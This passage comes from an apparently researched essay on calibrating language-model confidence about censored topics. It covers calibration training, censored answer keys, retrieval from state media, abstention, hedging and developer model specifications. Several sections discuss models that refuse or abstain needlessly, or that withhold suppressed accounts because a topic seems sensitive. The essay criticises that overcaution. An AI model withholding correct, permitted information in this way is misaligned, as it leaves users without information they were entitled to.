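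The training carried over only partly to the emergency cases. After training on the licensing cases, which it got right about half the time, the model ranked the emergency cases better than before, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to 0.75. But it stayed too cautious for cases it got right 81% of the time, so its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. A model trained on heavily censored topics could likewise be too cautious on lightly censored ones.

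SuffiCE deals with evidence in a prompt, which is easier to vary than gaps in a corpus because nobody can remove one article from a trained model and ask again. A developer could still add versions of a question that imitate censorship, such as one with only the state agency's articles and another that adds an independent report. The estimator can also be a different model from the one that answers. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters learned to predict how often the larger Kimi K2.6 would succeed, and its predictions were at least as accurate as Kimi's own by Brier score. Outside researchers might be able to train a similar estimator for a commercial model that they can only query.

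### Correcting confidence group by group

Multicalibration requires a model's confidence to match its accuracy at every level of confidence within each of a chosen set of groups. The groups can overlap, so a question about a dam in Turkmenistan could belong to "infrastructure", "asked in Turkmen" and "fewer than two effective sources" at once. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to language models.

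The standard procedure finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, sets that confidence to the observed accuracy, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. Each error is the share of all questions affected, multiplied by the squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

In the earlier example, a model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence, but it gets 85% right on 900 questions about well-covered topics and 35% right on 100 about narrowed ones. The error is 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.002 for the well-covered group and 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.020 for the narrowed one. The procedure first lowers the model's confidence on the narrowed group to 35%, then raises it to 85% on the well-covered group. Each step reduces the Brier score by the size of the error it removes, without changing any answer.

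The developer has to choose the groups. Detommaso and colleagues formed them by clustering similar prompts and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* compared several groupings for Qwen3-8B. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, one correction for all questions gave a Brier score of 0.148. Separate corrections by topic lowered it to 0.114, and adding groups based on the model's written reasoning lowered it to 0.109. Neither study grouped questions by the diversity of their sources, but a developer could form such groups directly from the warnings for few sources and state control.

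There is more evidence for grouping by language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) covers 325 combinations of model and language. Outside English, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Most of the mismatch came from knowledge questions rather than reasoning questions. The researchers used 500 labelled questions per language to fit one adjustment for each language, which made confidence more or less extreme. This reduced the ECE within languages from 4.1% to 2.9% without changing accuracy.

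Corrections are unreliable for groups with few labelled questions. If a model gets 35% of 100 labelled questions right, chance could easily make that figure wrong by five percentage points, or by about ten if there are only 25 questions. Detommaso and colleagues reduce the problem by correcting all answers above or below a given confidence together, so each correction is based on more questions. But someone still has to label those questions, and a topic with few sources may have few that anyone can label. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* also warns that a correction learned from trivia may fail on politics.

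### Teaching a model who published what

All these methods adjust confidence after pretraining, when information about which outlet a claim came from may already be lost. Adding the source to each document during pretraining might preserve it.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address before each document for the first 90% of training. The model had to predict only the text that followed the address. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way performed as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

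The labels also gave users some control over the model's answers. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no web address, 60.9% after a trivia site's address and 53.6% after 4chan's, a forum known for offensive posts. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests the labels helped mainly by showing which documents belonged together.

A developer could use this to look for disagreement between sources. If the model gave 1890 as the restaurant's opening year when prompted with the owner's web address and 1923 when prompted with the archive's, its confidence in either date should fall. Gao and colleagues used addresses to improve accuracy and reduce harmful text, not to compare sources. The method would find no disagreement if the archive had never published the licence.

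Two later studies suggest that labels have limits. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels made pretraining faster but broad ones had no noticeable effect, so a model might learn less from the label "state-controlled" than from each outlet's web address. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using text generated from artificial grammars, that labels helped when a later prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was, but did harm when the prompt was too short. A brief question about a minister contains few clues about what kind of text it is.

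Other methods train a model to name its sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, attached an identifier to each training document, then taught the model to cite the document behind an answer. The method worked on synthetic data. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset a response came from, which is less precise but easier to apply at scale. A citation to one article does not show how many independent reports support it, but a developer could look up the article and apply the copy detectors and ownership lists used for flags.

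Ideally, a model would learn for itself which sources to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this by giving famous people random aliases. Some training statements linked an alias to a person, and each began with one of two meaningless tags. Links with one tag always agreed with separate questions and answers about the alias, while links with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, without any questions about those aliases. The model absorbed the statements with the reliable tag slightly more fully, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

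In this experiment, a source was reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. In a one-sided corpus, the state agency agrees with nearly all the other text and the exiled journalist with almost none of it, so the same process could teach a model to rely on the agency. Learning to identify good sources may not be enough either, because models often fail to use that information. Ahdritz and Kleiman found a smaller gap between identifying good sources and relying on them in models that reasoned before answering.

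### When the answer key comes from the same record

RLCR, SuffiCE and multicalibration all require answers labeled right or wrong. On a censored subject, those labels may come from the same newspapers as the corpus, and training then increases the model's confidence in what those newspapers printed.

In the bridge example, half the bridges passed inspection, but 91% of the published results are passes. Suppose a developer uses RLCR to train a model that answers "passed" for every bridge. The table shows its average reward at two levels of confidence.

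| Stated confidence | Reward with a key from the newspapers | Reward with a key from the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 91% | 0.83 | 0.08 |

Training on the newspapers' answer key would raise a model's confidence from 50%, which is correct, to 91%. The developer would see the reward rise and the measured ECE fall to zero.

A wrong answer key can also reverse what SuffiCE teaches. Suppose a model answers 1890 when given only travel guides and 1923 when also given the restaurant's licence. If the key lists 1923, the model learns to be confident only when it has the licence. If the key wrongly lists 1890, the model learns to be confident with the guides alone and less confident once the licence is added.

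*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* suggests that a stronger language model could supply missing labels, but advises caution because that model's judgments may not match people's. Another risk on a censored subject is that the stronger model learned from the same newspapers.

### Answer keys from outside the record

Facts that governments once hid sometimes come out through a court case, an opened archive or a change of regime. A developer could ask a model about the events and check its answers against the later findings. The model's training data would have to end before the disclosure so that they didn't include those findings.

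Disclosure is also selective. Suppose an inquiry checks 100 official claims and finds 70 true and 30 false, and the press reports all 30 false claims but only 10 of the true ones. An answer key compiled from those reports would teach the model that official claims are right 25% of the time rather than 70%. The developer needs the inquiry's full list, including the true claims the press left out.

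Records from outside the censored area are available sooner. Satellite images can show whether a dam exists, and trading partners' customs records can be compared with a government's export figures. But foreigners can observe a dam more easily than a decision inside a ministry. The events they can check are also more likely to appear in uncensored foreign text, so a model may already do better on them than on events that nobody outside saw. If so, training on the checkable events would leave the model overconfident about the unseen ones.

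Outside records also contain errors, and their effect depends on whether the model shares them. If an answer key for yes-or-no questions is wrong at random 10% of the time, a model that is right on 95% of the questions will appear to be right on only 86%, and training will make it underconfident. If the key repeats the corpus's falsehoods, training will make the model overconfident. A developer may therefore do better with a somewhat inaccurate key from unrelated sources than with a polished one from the censored press.

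### A corpus censored on purpose

Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the facts, which would give them a complete answer key and let them remove whatever text they liked from the corpus. No one seems to have published an experiment in which they censor a corpus on purpose, measure the model's confidence and then test whether calibration training corrects it.

Several experiments come close to answering this question. Waight and colleagues added scripted news to a model's training but measured how favourable its answers were, rather than how confident. Churina and colleagues repeated false claims and counted wrong and unclear answers. Krestnikov measured how models divided probability between correct and false solutions to mathematical problems, which is a form of internal confidence. In one comparison, each problem had about 17 possible wrong solutions and the corpus contained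 one of them. Copying the corpus's frequencies would have given the correct solution a probability of 50%. The models gave it 55%, but only 43% when they could learn the pattern that determined which wrong solution appeared. Official falsehoods often follow a pattern too, but Krestnikov added errors instead of removing text, and did not train the models to express doubt.

A fuller experiment could work as follows:

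1. Invent several countries with thousands of bridges, ministers and protests, and keep a complete record of what happened.
2. Generate articles from many invented outlets, then make several corpora of equal length from them. One is complete. One keeps a random tenth of the articles and fills the space with unrelated text. One omits most failures, and another adds many reprints of the official account.
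3. Train the same model on each corpus. Ask about every event, including those no outlet reported, and record its internal probabilities, stated percentages and hedges.
4. Apply RLCR, SuffiCE and multicalibration to some of the topics, once with a key from the complete record and once with a key from the censored corpus.
5. Test the results on other topics and on kinds of censorship that the training did not include.

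The random and one-sided corpora would show whether confidence falls when coverage is thin and stays high when coverage is slanted. Comparing the two keys would show how much harm a censored key does. The last step would show whether a model had learned to recognise censorship or had only memorised a list of topics to doubt.

Some of the countries should have a free press, because a model can learn to be less confident about censored countries only if something distinguishes them from the others. In the earlier example, two countries' newspapers printed identical results, although 91% of bridges had passed where the press was free and 50% where it was censored. If the model cannot tell the countries apart, its best estimate is about 70% for both. If source labels or articles about censorship let it tell them apart, it can learn to state 91% and 50%. Comparing models trained with and without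 such clues would show which clues are worth adding to real corpora.

A model trained to be calibrated about an invented country might not be calibrated about a real one. The calibration that RLCR and SuffiCE achieved weakened on new question sets, and real editors are less consistent than a program that deletes nine failures in ten. Researchers would need to check the trained model against disclosed facts or outside records, but testing would require far fewer of these than training.

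### The cost of needless doubt

Training a model to doubt everything would reduce its confident errors on censored topics, but it would also make the model withhold many correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that can measure this trade-off, a rescaled form of the penalty rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one scores −*t*, and an abstention scores 0.

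On the same 1,000 questions with a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 80% confident answers them all. It gains 90 points on the well-covered topics and loses 40 on the narrowed ones, for a total of 50. If training lowers its confidence to 70% on every topic, it abstains on every question and scores zero, but if training lowers its confidence only on the narrowed topics, it abstains only on those and scores 90.

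Even an imprecise warning can be worthwhile. Avoiding the narrowed questions saves the model 40 points, and each needless abstention on a well-covered question loses it 0.1, so it gains overall if it wrongly abstains fewer than 400 times. If it needlessly abstains on facts that it gets right 99% of the time, such as the melting point of gold, the limit is about 167. The limit also depends on how much harm errors do. At a threshold of 0.5, where a wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains, the limit for ordinary well-covered questions drops from 400 to about 43.

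Choosing better which answers to show can reduce needless doubt without adding errors. Terven and colleagues decided which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show using either the model's own calibrated estimate that an answer was right or a separately trained selector. On trivia questions, averaged over two thresholds, the selector raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Right answers therefore rose from about 16% to 26% of all questions, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5%. Training the model itself to abstain brought no consistent gain, although each run used only 504 questions.

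The selector did not transfer well to the search questions in NQ-Open. It beat the model's own estimate there but still scored below zero, so a system that never answered would have done better.

Having models answer only when they are confident also leaves more questions unanswered in some languages than in others. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, each language had its own confidence threshold, set so that 95% of the answers given would be correct. Models could then answer 85% of the questions in English, 60% in Tamil and 73% overall. Setting the thresholds required labelled questions in each language. With 50 per language, accuracy on new questions was 93.7%, and with 500 it was 94.9%.

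## What should a model do when it recognises that its evidence is narrow?

A model that has learned to be less confident on topics where its evidence is narrow can respond to a question about one by searching for more evidence, abstaining, or answering and describing what is missing. Suppose a user asks whether a dam in Turkmenistan opened on schedule, and nearly everything the model has learned about it comes from the state press. A search might find a foreign engineer's report, or only more articles from the same press. Abstaining avoids repeating a false date but gives the user no information about the opening. Answering and describing the gap lets the user judge how far to trust the official date, provided they understand the description.

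### Searching further

Retrieval helps only if the new documents escaped the filter that narrowed the corpus. Li and colleagues tested what happens when they did not, by letting models search WorldStateMedia before answering the BorderLines questions about which country a disputed territory belongs to. The experiment covered 720 questions and four models from 2024. For each question, a program retrieved the state media articles most similar to it. The researchers varied two things:

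- **The language of the articles.** These were either the outlets' English pages, which mostly address foreigners, or their pages in other languages, which mostly address people at home.
- **The countries they came from.** The program searched either the media of one country, the one whose language the question was in, or the pooled media of every claimant.

Articles from one country moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. With English articles from one country, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R named the country in control more than twice as often when asked in that country's language as when asked in a rival's. English pages may present a government's case more forcefully, or models may adopt claims more readily in English. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

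Pooling the claimants' articles made every model more consistent across languages and narrowed the gap, but it produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which served as the answer key. Searching state media lowered that agreement in eight of the 16 combinations of model and search method and raised it in two. Searching Wikipedia instead raised it in seven of eight, which is unsurprising because Wikipedia was also the answer key.

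Sources can include both sides and still be lopsided. Li and colleagues counted 215,984 English articles from Russia's state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukraine's. The Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements on most topics related to Crimea. The totals in Russian and Ukrainian were much closer, at about 31,000 and 18,000 articles. A system that searched only English-language state media about Crimea would therefore find little except Russia's account, but it would find a good deal of both accounts if it searched in Russian and Ukrainian. These counts leave out private news outlets, which an ordinary web search would also return.

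In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) turned 1,901 news events from nine countries into questions and sent them to three search engines and four language models with web access. They varied the language of the question and the user's location, for a total of 49,207 requests. For people searching from their own country in its main language, 41.3% of the news sources that search engines returned were domestic. The share was 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o-mini and up to 11.6 points lower for Perplexity's Sonar.

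The researchers also calculated an effective number of news outlets. A value of 100 means that a system's answers to different questions share as many outlets as they would if the system drew them evenly from a pool of 100. For English questions about a single country, every language model had a lower number than the search engines. For questions in Spanish, Portuguese or French, GPT-4o-mini and Sonar drew on fewer outlets than the search engines, but Grok drew on more. The search engines gave local users 42 fewer effective outlets, on average, than they gave Americans searching in English.

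The models were small or old by late 2026, and the study counted sources without checking whether the answers were right. More domestic news is also not always better, because users may need foreign outlets where the government controls the press. But a user who expects web search to add local reporting to a model trained mostly on English will often get less local reporting than a search engine would have given them.

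Multilingual retrieval systems also favour documents in the language of the question or in languages with plentiful text, according to three studies from 2024 and 2025 cited by Li and colleagues. A question in Turkmen may therefore lead back to the Turkmen state press, or to English pages by people who have never seen the dam. Even when a system finds documents in several languages, the model may use them poorly. In research cited by Kerche and colleagues, models answered 57.6% of questions about recent news correctly when the documents were in five languages, and 61.6% when the documents had been translated into English.

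More searching of the same kind may therefore add text without adding evidence. For the dam, a system could search in the languages of neighbouring countries that share the river, and look for records that Turkmen editors do not control, such as satellite images or a turbine supplier's accounts. It should measure progress by the effective number of sources, which ten more reprints of an agency story would barely change.

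### When abstaining serves the user

Abstaining makes sense when a search has found nothing that could change the estimate and a wrong answer would do serious harm. Someone about to drive a lorry over a bridge is better off knowing that no trustworthy inspection result is available than hearing that the bridge probably passed. Abstaining also makes sense when a user asks for an exact count that nobody could have made, such as the number of deaths in a sealed-off city. The model can still state that soldiers fired on a crowd there if the evidence for that is good.

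An unexplained abstention can mislead. Suppose a user asks whether a protest took place, and the model accurately replies that it has no information about one. If the user assumes that the model would have known about most protests, they will conclude that there probably wasn't one. But a model that learned only from a censored press would almost always give that reply, whether or not people had protested, and the user would have no reason to suspect this.

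A fixed rule for abstaining can also let a government control when the model answers. If a model abstains whenever a claim has fewer than two effective sources, a government that closes three of its country's four independent newspapers could stop the model from answering questions about local politics. This could affect even readers abroad, whose press the government does not control. A system such as MKA, which abstains when a model's answers in several languages conflict, has a similar weakness. It might abstain on a claim if a government published denials of it in enough of those languages.

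A model furthers the censorship if it has a suppressed account but withholds it because the topic is sensitive or the sources are few. If an exiled journalist's report is the only independent account of a massacre, the lack of others may be a result of the censorship. The user needs to know about the report and that no other independent account exists. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar point about refusals in general in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They write that a model should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and they count the failure to provide useful information among its direct drawbacks.

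An evaluator can check whether a model abstains because evidence is thin or because a subject is censored by pairing events with equally thin coverage, one in a country with a free press and one in a censored country. If the model declines to discuss a poorly documented strike in both countries, its abstentions at least depend on the amount of evidence. If it declines only for the censored country, it may be treating the subject itself as forbidden.

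### Three answers to one question

Suppose that a search about the dam finds the following. The state news agency and three state newspapers report that it opened on schedule in 2023. A news site run by exiles quotes two workers who told it that the turbines did not run until 2025. A model could answer the user in at least three ways:

- **A bare hedge.** "The dam probably opened on schedule in 2023, but information on this subject may be incomplete, so I can't be certain."
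- **A false balance.** "Views differ. The government reports that the dam opened on schedule, while critics claim that it opened late. Both sides raise important points."
- **A description of the gap.** "The state news agency and three state newspapers report that the dam opened on schedule in 2023. The newspapers mostly repeat the agency, and I found no case in which any of them reported a delay to a government project, so they would probably have printed the same thing if it had opened late. An exile news site quotes two workers who say the turbines did not run until 2025. I found no satellite images or electricity records, which could settle the question. A delay seems more likely than not, at about 75%."

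A reader cannot tell from the bare hedge whether the model has seen two articles or two thousand, or who wrote them. The model also attaches "probably" to the official date, perhaps only because there are more official articles.

The falsely balanced answer is an improvement because it mentions the other account, but it treats the opening of a dam, which someone could check, as a matter of opinion. It also leaves out that one side's four outlets amount to little more than one source, and that the other side has specified what its witnesses saw. A government could get this answer on any subject by issuing a denial. If satellite images had shown an empty reservoir in 2024, the same wording would be even worse, because it would hide evidence strong enough to settle the dispute.

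The third answer explains which reports its estimate depends on, so a reader who distrusts the exile site can lower the estimate. The 75% figure comes from comparing how likely each report would be if the dam had opened late and if it had opened on time. Suppose half of comparable projects open late, and the state press always reports an on-time opening when a project opens on time and does so 95% of the time when it opens late. Suppose the exile site is three times as likely to report a delay when there has been one as when there hasn't. The odds of a delay are then 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 to 1, or about 74%. Different assumptions would give a different figure.

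This kind of answer is longer, and every sentence in it could be wrong. A model might say it found no earlier report of a delay when it never looked for one. It might also count the three newspapers as separate confirmation, as GPT-5.5 did with papers from a single drug trial until researchers told it to group them. A developer would do better to have a program count the sources and list the missing records, then give the results to the model. Someone who asks for the melting point of gold just wants a number, so not every answer needs a description of the evidence.

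### How readers respond to hedges

A carefully worded doubt is useful only if people act on it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", but not the answer itself. The participant then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

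The researchers also measured how often models answered exam questions wrongly when they used very confident wording. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often a person would rely on a confident wrong answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, all from 2024.

| Language | People relied on confident wording | GPT-4o was wrong when its wording was confident | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
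|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

On average, people relied on confident wording 65% of the time. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated risk ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak. The extra hedging did not protect Japanese readers, because the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Hedging is so common in Japanese that readers may treat it as politeness. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities than most others to confident phrases, which seems to conflict with this. But their participants put a number on a phrase, while the bilingual participants decided whether to look something up,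 and the two responses need not match.

Leaving out the hedge makes matters worse. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatically confident ones, so a model that gives the official date of the dam's opening without comment may persuade readers as much as one that calls the date certain.

The estimates in the table combine two sets of questions, and the risk would change with harder or easier ones. The participants also saw only a few opening words, so the study does not show whether they would have made better use of a description of the sources. Researchers could test that by showing the three answers about the dam to separate groups and asking each group to estimate the chance of a delay. They should test each language separately, since a description that works in English might read as routine caution in Japanese.

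### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's current constitution, introduced in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*, Claude's uncertainty should be calibrated and based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of a government or an official scientific body. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Askell and Carlsmith use the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy, and treat them as a breach of honesty. They also count selective emphasis and misleading but technically true statements as deception. By these standards, the bare hedge about the dam would be a fault if the model had a better estimate and withheld it to avoid offence.

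Under the constitution, Claude should be even-handed on political subjects by default, use neutral terms and remain accurate and comprehensive. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses that build products on Claude may change some of these defaults, within limits.

The condition about consensus is difficult to apply to narrowed text. State press reports all agree that the dam opened on time, so a model that judged consensus by counting articles would find one and might present only the official account. The opposite error is possible when a government floods the web with denials of a well-documented massacre, making it appear disputed. Judging consensus therefore requires information about how the agreement or disagreement arose. Neutral wording requires similar judgment. In the articles that Li and colleagues studied, Russian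 outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, and Ukrainian ones that Russia "annexed" it. Avoiding both words could leave a reader unaware of how the territory changed hands.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a revision of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organises the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A model that tells users where its evidence is narrow would serve both values.

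Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" and "Assume an objective point of view" among the defaults in an earlier version of the Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest revision with the text it replaced and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves a model with little guidance on hard cases. One hard case is a factual question on which one government wrote nearly all the evidence.

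These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models can fall short, as Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters report.

### Who decides that an environment is narrowed?

To describe a gap, someone has to judge that a press is not free to report certain facts, and governments will dispute that judgment. One reason to use outside measures, such as the World Press Freedom Index or State Media Monitor, is that a model cannot work out the reporting rate from the reports alone, whereas an outside organisation can examine laws, ownership and the treatment of journalists. Another is that the organisation can publish its method so that others can challenge a rating, while a developer's private list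 might reflect which markets the company hopes to enter.

Waight and colleagues found a correlation between press freedom and models' answers, which is some evidence that these measures track a real influence. But the people who rate press freedom may read much of the same English-language reporting that models learn from, and part of the correlation could come from that shared source.

One objection to outside measures is that they are slanted too, because whoever designs them decides which pressures count. State Media Monitor assesses state control, so it provides little information about a private newspaper that protects its owner or its largest advertiser. If a model attached warnings only to state media, its users might conclude that all other outlets were free of pressure.

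The ratings class some democracies' state media as controlled. Under the 2025 labels, all of the British, French and German state media pages in the English part of WorldStateMedia count as independent, but all of the South African ones and 85.5% of the Spanish ones count as controlled. So do 58.3% of the American ones, because of the new label for the US Agency for Global Media. This is evidence against the charge that such measures always spare Western governments. But every American page would have counted as independent a year earlier, so a single labelling decision can greatly change the results. It does not change the accuracy of articles already published, such as a Voice of America article from 2015.

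A different proposal is to judge outlets in every country and institution by how often they report facts that embarrass whoever has power over them. Suppose outside records establish 50 facts that embarrass an organisation and 50 that flatter it. One outlet reports 40 of the embarrassing facts and 45 of the flattering ones. Another reports 3 and 45. The second outlet omits 94% of the embarrassing facts, so its silence is weak evidence that nothing embarrassing happened, whether it belongs to a ministry, a church or a mining company. Evaluators could test a language model the same way by checking what it reports about its own developer.

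The same test can give different results for different countries. A developer who issued equal numbers of warnings about every country to look fair would create another false balance. The test also has a serious weakness, because it depends on embarrassing facts becoming public. Hardly any do where censorship is nearly complete, so the most effective censor would have the shortest record of suppression. Outside measures such as laws, ownership and arrests may then be the only evidence available. People could also dispute the choice of facts, so the list would need contributors who distrust each other.

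Hiding names can reduce one kind of bias in applying a test. When Li and colleagues had a Claude model compare Russian and Ukrainian accounts of Crimea, they labelled the two sides "Source A" and "Source B" in random order. A developer could similarly describe an outlet's ownership and record without naming its country, then add the country's name and check whether the model still gives the same warning. An article's content may still reveal where it came from, as it surely did for some of the Crimea articles.

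Until people agree on a measure, a model can say who applied a label instead of adopting it. A reader can check and reject the statement "State Media Monitor classifies this agency as state-controlled", unlike one that simply calls the agency propaganda. If the answer depends on the label, the model can give both results. For example, it can say that a reader who trusts the Turkmen press would think the dam probably opened on time, while one who doesn't would think a delay more likely.

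Outside researchers may soon be able to check how evenly OpenAI treats its sources. In August 2026 the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Kerche and colleagues explain that OpenAI must now assess the risks from how it finds and selects sources, and that approved researchers can request data to study risks such as a loss of media pluralism.
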